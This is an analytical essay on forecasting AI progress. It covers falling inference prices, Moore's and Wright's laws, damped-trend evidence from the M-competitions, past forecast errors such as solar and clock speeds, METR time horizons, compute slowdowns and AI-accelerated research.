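*The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. This is much closer to Epoch AI's 13-fold than to the extremes of the March 2025 estimates, many of which came from levels that models had reached only months before. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post, put the fall at about 30-fold a year and said it was accelerating. These estimates cover different benchmarks, periods and levels, so the differences between them are weak evidence that the pace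 changed.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate, using a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use. Zhu regresses each month's prices on the models' capability, so the index measures price changes at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), which is a 1.7-fold fall, compared with Epoch AI's 13-fold.

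One reason for the gap is that Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest. But that doesn't explain most of it, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above two fixed levels of capability, and those prices fell by only 37% and 57% a year. Zhu used prices per token, so the index misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens to answer a question. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but had only one count of each model's token use, taken in summer 2026, and couldn't tell whether that price had risen or fallen. The data covered 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's series of cheapest options, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

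The measured fall in prices also depends on the scale used for capability. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that models might have seen in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the gaps between their scores did. As a result, the yearly fall in prices shrank from 59% to 32% in the version of the index that uses capability scores as they are.

Zhu's index also seems to show prices levelling off. All of its fall came in 2025, and it rose slightly from January to July 2026. At the average pace it would have dropped by about 26% in those seven months, and Zhu's interval for the period excludes a drop that large. But two of the index's eighteen monthly changes account for half the total fall, and a single cheap model, GPT-5 nano, accounts for 43% of the largest change. A similar launch could therefore end the seven-month pause.

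### Moore's law and Wright's law

Economists have two standard formulas for the falling cost of a technology. The first generalizes Moore's law, originally an observation about the number of components on a chip, and assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright proposed the second in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. In Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, the total number of units ever made. If $p$ is the cost, $t$ the time in years and $X$ cumulative output, the two laws are

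$$\text{Moore: } p=p_0e^{-\mu t},\qquad \text{Wright: } p=aX^{-w}.$$

Under Wright's law, each doubling of $X$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. If $w$ is 0.32, for example, the cost falls by 20% per doubling.

The laws coincide if yearly output $q$ has always grown exponentially. With $q=q_0e^{gt}$, adding up all past output gives $X=q_0e^{gt}/g$, so cumulative output grows at the same rate $g$. Putting this into Wright's law gives

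$$p=a\left(\frac{q_0}{g}\right)^{-w}e^{-wgt},$$

which is Moore's law with $\mu=wg$. More generally, the rate at which cost falls under Wright's law is $w$ times $q/X$, the year's output as a share of all output so far. When output stops growing, each year adds the same amount to an ever larger total, so that share shrinks and the price falls more slowly.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If we treat that as output growth and assume it had long been steady, a 13-fold yearly price fall implies a $w$ of 1.68. The table shows what Wright's law would then predict if output growth slowed.

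| Output from now on | Price fall in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 4.6-fold a year | 13-fold | 13-fold | 13-fold |
| Doubles each year | 7.1-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Stays constant | 4.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold |

I wouldn't rely on these figures as forecasts. A $w$ of 1.68 means the price falls by 69% with each doubling of output, compared with about 20% for solar panels. Either production experience explains only a small part of the fall in AI prices, or the number of useful answers has grown far faster than the chips' capacity. In the first case, slower growth in output would matter much less than the table suggests.

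Historical data can't easily decide between Wright's law and Moore's. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used rolling-origin tests to compare six formulas on cost and output data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was almost as good. Output had usually grown roughly exponentially, and the two laws agree when it does. The near tie is therefore little help in choosing between them once an industry's growth slows.

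### A five-year forecast from four yearly prices

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors of a Moore's-law forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_{t+1}=y_t-\mu+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

In a random walk, the log cost falls each year by an average of $\mu$, plus a random shock $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $K$. The shocks are permanent, so an unexpectedly cheap model lowers the starting point for every later year, whereas a point's error on a fitted line has no effect on later points. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and extends the average past change.

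Two sources of error add up. Over $\tau$ future years the shocks contribute a variance of $\tau K^2$. The average of $m$ past changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecaster multiplies that average by $\tau$, which contributes $\tau^2K^2/m$. The standard error of the forecast is therefore

$$K\sqrt{\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making each forecast from only a few years of data. The errors were larger than the formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for that correlation, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well. Technologies that improved faster also tended to improve less evenly, which suggests that fast-falling AI prices are harder to forecast.

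Even Epoch AI's longest price series is too short to support a precise forecast. On 20 November of 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the cheapest model in the series that matched GPT-3 on MMLU cost $60, $20, $0.56 and $0.07 per million tokens. The price fell by factors of 3, 36 and 8, an average of 9.5-fold a year. The three changes give $K=1.25$ in natural logs, so a typical shock multiplies or divides the price by about 3.5. The forecast is a further fall of about 77,000-fold over the next five years. The next table shows how uncertain this forecast is and how much the uncertainty would shrink with longer series that had the same $K$.

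| Yearly prices available | Middle 50% of outcomes | 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | within a factor of 41 | within a factor of 300 million |
| 6 | 19 | 57,000 |
| 11 | 11 | 2,300 |
| 21 | 8.5 | 680 |

The 95% interval from four prices is too wide to be useful, running from far above the original $60 to a price too small to matter. Much of its width comes from estimating $K$ from only three changes. Even a forecaster who knew $\mu$ and $K$ exactly would have a 95% interval of a factor of 240 either way, because future shocks would still be unpredictable. For the same four prices, the formula for a fitted line gives a factor of about 15,000, which is far too narrow if the shocks are permanent.

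Quarterly prices would improve the estimate of $K$ but not the estimate of the average yearly fall. In a random walk, that average depends only on the first and last prices and the time between them.

### List prices, providers' costs and the price of the best model

All these estimates use list prices, which can fall without any improvement in technology. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that the price of the same model often varied tenfold between providers, and estimated that many proprietary models sold at a substantial mark-up. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, and that this subsidy may explain part of the fall.

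Suppose a provider first charges twice what it costs to run a model, and later charges half. That change cuts the price fourfold. Over one year, it would turn a 3.25-fold fall in cost into a 13-fold fall in price. Over five years, it would turn a 9.9-fold yearly fall into a 13-fold one. Changing margins could therefore explain much of a steep fall in a short series, and perhaps some of the fast early fall that Roodman and Bye found, but not a 13-fold yearly fall that continues for years. *The Price of Progress* tries to isolate the technical part by looking only at open models, where competition keeps margins low, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

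A buyer's total cost can level off even if the AI's price falls steadily because, as another reader pointed out, finished work also requires retries, checks and human approval. If a task needs $5 of AI and $5 of review, and only the AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, the total drops from $10 to $5.38 after one year and to $5.03 after two.

A falling price for a fixed level of performance also doesn't mean that the best model gets cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the price of a token halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These prices fall much more slowly than the price of a fixed level of performance because the models in each tier also improve. *The Price of Progress* finds that running the best models costs 3 to 18 times as much each year, as they grow larger and reason for longer. A company that spends $1,000 a month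 on AI could get the same performance a year later for $100 to $200, but if it always switched to the best model, the same amount of work would cost $3,000 to $18,000.

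## How have straight-line and slowing forecasts fared in the past?

The most systematic evidence on trend forecasts comes from the M-competitions, a series of forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis started. The first reported its results in 1982. The organizers collect past data, hold back the last part of each series and score forecasts of it. The contests are a fairer test than famous successes and failures because the organizers didn't choose the series for how the trends ended.

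Holt's method extends the current slope in a straight line, and another of the methods differs only in damping that trend. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) compared the two on the 1,001 series of the first competition. *The Optimised Theta Method* (Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2015) reran both on the 3,003 series of the third, known as M3.

| Series | Average error, undamped | Average error, damped | Reduction |
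|---|---|---|---|
| First competition, all forecasts | 18.1% | 16.2% | 10% |
| One step ahead | 8.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Twelve steps ahead (monthly series only) | 19.9% | 16.7% | 16% |
| M3, all forecasts | 15.2% | 13.5% | 11% |
| M3, yearly series | 19.6% | 17.2% | 12% |
| M3, monthly series | 16.0% | 14.2% | 11% |

Damping helped in every row, and in the first competition it helped more at longer range. But the median error in that competition fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so most of the benefit came from avoiding a minority of very large misses. The choice of starting values mattered even more than damping. The organizers' version of Holt's method had an average error of 22.9%, and Gardner and McKenzie reduced it to 18.1% by changing only those values.

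On the yearly M3 series, Holt's undamped straight-line trend had an average error of 19.6%, higher than the 17.9% from repeating the last observed value. Theta, the method that won M3, was a compromise between the two. Gardner (2006) explains in *Exponential smoothing* that it is equivalent to smoothing the level and then adding half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data.

The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists damping first among its principles for economic forecasting. It also points out that the error measure used in M3 and M4 penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. This works against damping on rising series, so the scoring doesn't explain damping's lead. Combinations of methods also did well, making up 12 of the 17 most accurate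 entries, according to *The M4 Competition*.

### Why damping helps

Damping can improve forecasts even if trends never slow gradually. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) describes a model in which a trend continues unchanged for another period with probability $\phi$ and otherwise breaks. In the simplest version, growth stops when the trend breaks. The chance that it is still going after $i$ periods is $\phi^i$, so if each period of growth adds $b$, the expected total gain over $h$ periods is $b(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)$, the same as in the damped forecast. The damped forecast curves smoothly because it averages over many possible dates for a sudden stop.

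For the time horizon, a $\phi$ of 0.9 per quarter reduced a 330-fold rise over three years to a 23-fold one. In this model, the trend has a 28% chance of lasting the full three years and producing the 330-fold rise. Otherwise the rise is smaller, sometimes much smaller, and reporting only the 23-fold figure leaves out this spread.

When Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped method to the M3 series, it damped the trend in 84% of them, or 70% with different starting values. For the yearly series, the shares were about 71% and 57%. So even in ordinary business and population data, a sizeable minority of series showed no sign that the trend should be damped.

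### How far do business series resemble AI?

The International Institute of Forecasters breaks down the M3 series into company, industry and national economic data, finance and demography. No named category covers technological performance, and few of the series can have grown nearly as fast as AI has improved. Forecasts that repeated the last value of each yearly series missed by an average of 18% over the next six years. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, the same method would miss by 149% after one year.

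A strong trend weakens the case for damping. In a sample of 111 series from the first competition, most of the yearly series had strong trends, and damping made almost no difference to the accuracy of their forecasts. But the sample had only 20 yearly series, and damping did improve forecasts for the 645 yearly series in M3. The first competition also included a commercial system that damped every trend. Gardner and McKenzie found that its long-range forecasts were well below the outcomes on series with strong trends.

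Most of these tests also damped gains in plain units, while forecasts of the time horizon usually extend growth on a log scale. Taylor (2003), in *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend*, damped percentage growth instead and got encouraging results on the monthly M3 series. Castle and colleagues recommend logs for about 97% of the yearly M4 series, though they deliberately designed their rule to favour logs. One of their methods then halves the growth rate on the log scale, which would cut the time horizon's growth from 6.9-fold a year to 2.6-fold.

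So far, damping would have made AI forecasts worse. Extending a straight line through the first seven models in the ECI series gives a forecast of 160.1 for June 2026, when the actual score was 162.5. Damping the line's slope with a $\phi$ of 0.9 per quarter from October 2025 lowers the forecast to 158.7, and halving the slope lowers it to about 156. However, this is only one outcome, eight months ahead, and damping is mainly meant to protect against a break in the trend, which hadn't happened.

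### Forecasts of levelling that came too early

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting growth to level off too early. Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace, compared the International Energy Agency's (IEA) outlooks with what happened. The outlooks published from 2002 to 2010 projected that 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar would be added in 2015, but the actual figure was about 50. The agency kept projecting roughly constant yearly additions, which is a linear trend in total capacity, while actual additions were growing rapidly.

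The IEA replied that its main scenarios showed where existing policies would lead and weren't forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of a scenario that assumes no new policies, but not of more ambitious ones. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive scenarios were far too low. In the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, solar additions peak at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world had already added 593 gigawatts in 2024, according to LUT University figures in pv magazine.

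The IEA's 2025 outlook will provide another test. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that solar additions average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year in the outlook's two scenarios, close to the 2024 level.

The agency's critics expect slower percentage growth too. Yearly additions grew from 50 gigawatts in 2015 to 593 in 2024, or about 32% a year. They may reach 3,000 gigawatts a year during the 2030s, according to the analysis in pv magazine. If that happened in 2035, growth would average 16% a year from 2024, half the earlier rate. The IEA's mistake was to expect yearly additions to stop growing almost at once.

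For decades, the United Nations assumed in its central projections that birth rates in low-fertility countries would stop falling and partly recover. In 2022 it projected about 0.9 births per woman for South Korea in 2023, but the actual rate was 0.72. The rate then rose to 0.75 in 2024, so the UN may have been right to expect a turn but wrong about when it would come and at what level.

South Korea is an extreme case, and people cite it because the projection failed. The UN's projections of world population have been much more accurate. In 1958 the UN forecast 6.28 billion people for 2000, within about 4% of the actual figure. Critics and defenders can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the UN's forecasting, depending on whether they pick one country or the world total.

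### Growth that did stop

The official airspeed record, one of Scott Alexander's examples, rose from 1,004 km/h in 1947 to 3,332 km/h in 1965, doubling about every ten years. Extending that exponential in 1965 would have put the record past 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, in the late 1990s. A straight-line forecast would have given about 11,000 km/h by 2025. The record has stood at about 3,530 km/h since 1976, far below both forecasts.

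Processor clock speeds are a better test, because the industry published its forecast in advance. In 2001, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a joint forecast by the world's chipmakers, projected on-chip speeds of 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and nearly 29 in 2016. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, but the fastest processors for ordinary PCs still ran below 4 gigahertz in 2010. The forecasters were experts with detailed plans for the next generations of chips, and their nine-year forecast was about three times the actual speed.

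Chipmakers continued to fit more transistors on each chip and used them for additional processor cores, but an analyst who followed only clock speed would have missed this growth and seen a plateau. The same could happen with AI if models stopped improving on the kind of task in METR's suite but kept improving on others.

### Dated forecasts of AI progress

In January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. This forecast is unusually easy to score because it named a measure, a date and a range. The March revision raised the guess to over 100 hours, and its notes show how much the forecast had depended on the period used to estimate the slope. All the trend forecasts below start from a time horizon of about 5 hours in January.

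| Basis of forecast | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 212 days, the trend since 2019 | 16 hours |
| Two doublings a year, Cotra's rule of thumb | 20 hours |
| Cotra's January median | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 118 days, the trend since 2024 | 43 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, the trend in 2025 | 54 hours |
| Cotra's revised guess | over 100 hours |

In November, Faisal reported a working week, which is roughly 40 hours. At METR's latest doubling time, that would become about 52 hours by the end of December, so the two exponentials based on recent data are the closest so far. The January median looks too low by about half, and the revised guess looks too high by a similar factor.

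Cotra made the larger revision partly because of one high measurement and partly because very long projects tend to break into shorter pieces. A model that can reliably do two-week tasks might therefore manage much longer ones, and the horizon could then grow superexponentially. The November figure shows no sign of this yet, but it comes from a new task suite, so it can be compared only roughly with forecasts made for the old one.

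Cotra concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. That approach would have worked in 2026, but a year earlier a forecaster could have expected too much acceleration. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt reviewed a very fast scenario he had taken seriously, in which the horizon might have reached about eight hours by then. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2.3 hours on the task suite it then used. Progress had been somewhat faster than the long-run trend but far slower than in the fast scenario, and ryan_greenblatt lowered his odds of very early automation of AI research.

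Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. The fast case had been wrong about August 2025, but it was only months early.

### The superexponential path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures published in April 2025, described still faster progress. Its forecasters gave weight to both an exponential and a superexponential trend in the time horizon. In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ days, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

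$$T(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{n-1})=10\,T\,(1-0.9^n).$$

However large $n$ becomes, the total never exceeds $10T$, so the horizon reaches infinity after ten times the length of the first doubling.

The next table tests a simple version of this path. Both curves start at one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the first doubling takes 118 days in each. That is METR's doubling time, which forecasters already had when the scenario appeared. Later doublings get faster only in the superexponential curve.

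| Date | Exponential | Superexponential | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5.0 hours | 5.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| February 2026 | 7.6 hours | 9.8 hours | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | 41 hours | 160 hours | about 40 hours |

In February 2026 the superexponential curve was more accurate than the plain exponential, and a forecaster could have taken Claude Opus 4.6 as support for it. By November the superexponential was four times too high, while the exponential was almost exactly right. A match that close must be partly luck, since METR's measurements are far less precise. The table tests only the shape of the curve, not the whole *AI 2027* scenario, which also used a stricter standard of reliability and several other steps. The superexponential curve reaches infinity in May 2028, and the gap between it and the exponential will soon be larger than the measurement error.

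AI Futures graded its own 2025 predictions in early 2026 and found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, in its scenario the best agents scored 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score that August was about 75%. Progress was still fast by historical standards.

### How much can a handful of cases show?

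Solar power and clock speeds became well-known examples because the forecasts failed so badly. Trends that continued or faded as expected get less attention. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) opens with a Microsoft chief executive's prediction that the iPhone would never gain a significant market share. A correct prediction that another phone would fail would probably not have become as famous. These examples therefore show that forecasters have made large errors in both directions, but we can't use them to estimate how often growth continues.

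Even a fair sample would have to be large to show which kind of forecast does better. Suppose straight-line forecasts beat slowing ones in 60% of cases. In a random sample of four cases, straight-line forecasts would still fail to win more than half about 52% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 60% from an even split would take about 200 independent cases. The M-competitions have thousands of series, but nobody has close to 200 independent forecasts of frontier AI.

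The AI forecasts above are also far from independent. Cotra, ryan_greenblatt and AI Futures all forecast METR's time horizon over the same two years, so one strong model could make every cautious forecast look too low. Ge and colleagues' failed S-curve covers the same period. These forecasts are better treated as evidence about a single episode, in which growth continued at roughly the pace of 2024 and 2025.

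Long-run records of other technologies, such as the 62 that Nagy and colleagues tested, avoid some of this dependence. But researchers can study only technologies with many years of data, and people are more likely to keep such data for technologies that succeed. These records therefore tend to make continued progress look more common than it is.

Trends that attract attention because they are unusually steep can also be expected to slow somewhat, since part of an exceptional growth rate is often good luck, which doesn't usually persist. This effect should be small for the whole METR series, which covers many doublings, but larger for a slope taken from the best recent year. However, Makridakis and colleagues give a reason not to correct for it by instinct. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that most experts forecast no better than simple extrapolation and were slow to change their minds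 when new evidence arrived.

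## What could make progress slow down or speed up, apart from the trend itself?

The thirteen ECI scores are compatible with a pace that fell by 30% and with one that tripled. With a range that wide, a forecast depends largely on the forecaster's prior beliefs, which are best based on what drives progress, mainly computing power and research. Tracking these drivers can also give earlier warning of a slowdown. If progress began to slow today, forecasters would need more than a year of new ECI scores to have an even chance of detecting it. But Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, so forecasters can already see much of the computing power of 2028 in orders and building sites.

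Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the better guide to tasks AI can already do at a basic level, but a poor guide to tasks it can't do at all. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

Forecasts that reason from causes also have weak points. Erdil puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 10% or more, partly by assuming that the computation needed to find the right algorithms is equally likely to be any power of ten up to $10^{45}$ operations, a limit based on evolution. A different assumption about the computation needed would give a very different probability.

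### Compute in, capability out

In the simplest causal model, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. That is the number of calculations used to train a model, $C$, multiplied by a factor $A$ for how efficiently the algorithms use them:

$$\text{ECI}=a+b\log_{10}(A\,C).$$

If $A$ and $C$ grow exponentially, each by a constant factor every year, the logarithm rises by a constant amount each year, so the ECI rises linearly.

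Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that capabilities rise by 14 ECI points a year and training compute grows fivefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about another 3.5 each year. Together, these make effective compute grow 17.5-fold a year, or 1.24 powers of ten, so each power of ten corresponds to about 11.3 ECI points. The next table shows the pace of progress if compute growth slows.

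| Yearly growth in training compute | ECI points a year, algorithms unaffected | ECI points a year, algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (recent trend) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 3.6-fold | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| 2.5-fold | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 1.4-fold | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| None | 6.1 | 0 |

The last column accounts for researchers needing compute to test new algorithms. If annual compute growth fell from fivefold to fourfold, threefold and then twofold, and algorithmic progress were unaffected, the ECI would gain 14.0, 12.9, 11.5 and 9.5 points in successive years, a slowing curve with no ceiling.

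The relative contributions of compute and algorithms to recent progress are uncertain. The 95% interval for algorithmic progress is about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, so compute could account for 31% to 71% of the recent pace.

### How long can compute keep growing fivefold?

Compute for the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs have had to last longer or use a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI found that training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, compute growth drops to 3.6-fold a year. If the largest runs also can't take a bigger share of the chips, it drops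 to 2.5-fold.

Spending may slow too. The Chinese news article *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) collects several forecasts. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then to grow much more slowly or not at all by early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' capital spending to drop to 12% in 2028, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10% that year. Forecasts for 2027 differ too, with Goldman Sachs expecting 50% growth for the largest companies and the research firm Entext expecting about 25%.

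Compute can keep growing after spending levels off, because companies keep most of the chips they already have. If yearly spending has always doubled, the total ever spent has also doubled each year. When spending stops growing, that total still rises by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second, and the new chips are better than the old ones.

Construction and power are already causing delays. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at AI companies, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres. But the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The same page estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy efficient each year, so a company with no extra power could still get the 1.4-fold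 growth in the table by replacing its chips.

None of this has stopped the leading companies yet. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It expects the two companies' computing capacity to grow about fourfold for another year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Strong demand helps pay for more chips, but serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise train new models.

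Training text is a separate limit. The post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that text may already be somewhat scarce for training with 2026 levels of compute, and will probably be very scarce by 2028 to 2030. It adds that this prediction relies on research that assumed unlimited data, so a few years of work on the shortage could find ways around it. *Slowdown After 2028* combines the limits and expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Starting from fivefold a year, that means growth of 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, close to the table's 1.4-fold row.

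The evidence supports a slowdown in compute from about 2028 much better than one in 2027, but the forecasts for 2028 come mostly from banks and analysts, whose views have changed quickly.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues turned the compute argument into a forecast for METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to a standard formula from the economics of research:

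$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $E$ is the compute spent on experiments, $\lambda$ sets how much it helps, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That ratio stays constant only if the percentage growth rate of $A$ is $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. So if compute growth halves, algorithmic progress gradually slows to half its earlier rate, and so does growth in the time horizon.

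To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since all the models in a family use the same algorithms. On log scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They then forecast time horizons using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success would be delayed by seven years. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay for even a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

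Those dates are already outdated, because they assume the old seven-month doubling time and the best models reached a horizon of roughly a working week in November 2026. The proportional rule is still useful. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 110 days, the pace in METR's November update, then a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold would lengthen the doubling time to about 193 days. A one-month horizon would arrive about six months later than on the current trend, and a one-year horizon about fifteen months later.

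The rule has a weakness familiar from Moore's and Wright's laws. Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so we can't tell from that period what happens to one when the other slows. The rule has also failed once. Horizons grew faster after 2024 without a matching acceleration in compute, so something besides compute must have changed.

### S-curves on top of one another

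One candidate is a new technique. Techniques usually give large gains early and small ones later, but a series of them can add up to a straight line. Suppose each new technique eventually adds 14 ECI points along its own S-curve, taking about a year and a half to go from 10% to 90% of its contribution. If one technique passes its midpoint every year, the total rises at close to 14 points a year, never more than 4% faster or slower. (The theorem of Ge and colleagues multiplies S-curves instead, which amounts to adding them on a log scale.)

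Now suppose researchers find no successor to the latest technique.

| Time from the midpoint of the last technique | Pace, ECI points a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months before | 13.0 |
| At the midpoint | 12.5 |
| 6 months after | 6.7 |
| 12 months after | 2.0 |

The pace barely changes until the last technique is half used up, and then it collapses within a year. A forecaster who tracks only total progress would get almost no warning, so it is better to track each technique separately. Warning signs would include smaller gains from each tenfold increase in compute spent on the current technique, and the lack of a newer technique that is improving quickly from a small base.

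In 2025, AI developers seem to have shifted from pretraining towards reinforcement learning, which had become a cheaper way to improve models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less compute for pretraining than its predecessor. GPT-5 still set a new ECI record.

Scaling up reinforcement learning may have taken little extra compute only because developers had done so little of it. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows 25-fold a year while the total grows fivefold, its share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two, and would pass 100% before the end of the third. From then on, it can grow no faster than the total. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute spent on reinforcement learning, the yearly gains from it then halve, because 25-fold growth equals two fivefold increases and the developer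 can now manage only one a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted this kind of slowdown, with doubling times returning to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of compute spending. Even if the old pace then returns, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven leaves horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

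The explanation fits the timing of the 2024 speed-up, which came before AI could plausibly have done much of the research. Its forecast has done less well so far. According to Faisal, METR's November update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the ECI trend line. But the author allowed until 2027 for the forecast to come true, and a temporary boost looks the same as a permanent one until it ends. The explanation would be much easier to test if developers published how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

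### AI that speeds up AI research

Kwa and colleagues expected that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat. They also thought AI would probably do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up growth again. Horizons reached that range in 2026, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

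Whether such a speed-up keeps growing depends on a race between extra research effort and diminishing returns. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour $L$, which makes the growth rate of algorithms proportional to

$$\frac{L^{\alpha\lambda}\,E^{(1-\alpha)\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the weight of labour relative to compute. Suppose AI does the research and its useful labour grows as $A^{\varphi}$, so that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies labour by $2^{\varphi}$. If compute for experiments stays fixed, the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\alpha\lambda\varphi-\beta}$. It rises over time only if

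$$r=\varphi\cdot\alpha\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\beta}>1.$$

For OpenAI, they cite estimates of 0.67 for $\alpha$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, so $r$ is about $0.64\varphi$. If useful labour doubles whenever efficiency doubles, $r$ is 0.64 and the feedback dies out. $r$ exceeds 1 only if each doubling of efficiency roughly triples useful labour.

Small differences in $r$ matter. With $\beta$ at 1, an $r$ of 0.64 makes each doubling of efficiency take 28% longer than the one before, while an $r$ of 1.3 makes each take 19% less time. In the second case, infinitely many doublings would take only about five times as long as the first, though in practice some other limit would intervene.

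*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), by a researcher at Forethought, assesses the new evidence in three stages that match the three factors in $r$. Better AI supplies more research labour ($\varphi$), more labour adds to total research effort ($\alpha$), and more effort improves the AI ($\lambda/\beta$). Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than expected, since about two years' worth of ECI progress produced a very large increase in labour. There is little evidence on the second link. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Davidson thinks an accelerating loop is now more likely but that it "could still go either way".

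A draft Davidson posted six days earlier treated the same evidence as ruling out the strong bottleneck view. The later, softer wording is easier to defend because most of METR's evidence is redacted. The draft also estimated that fully automated AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway feedback loop.

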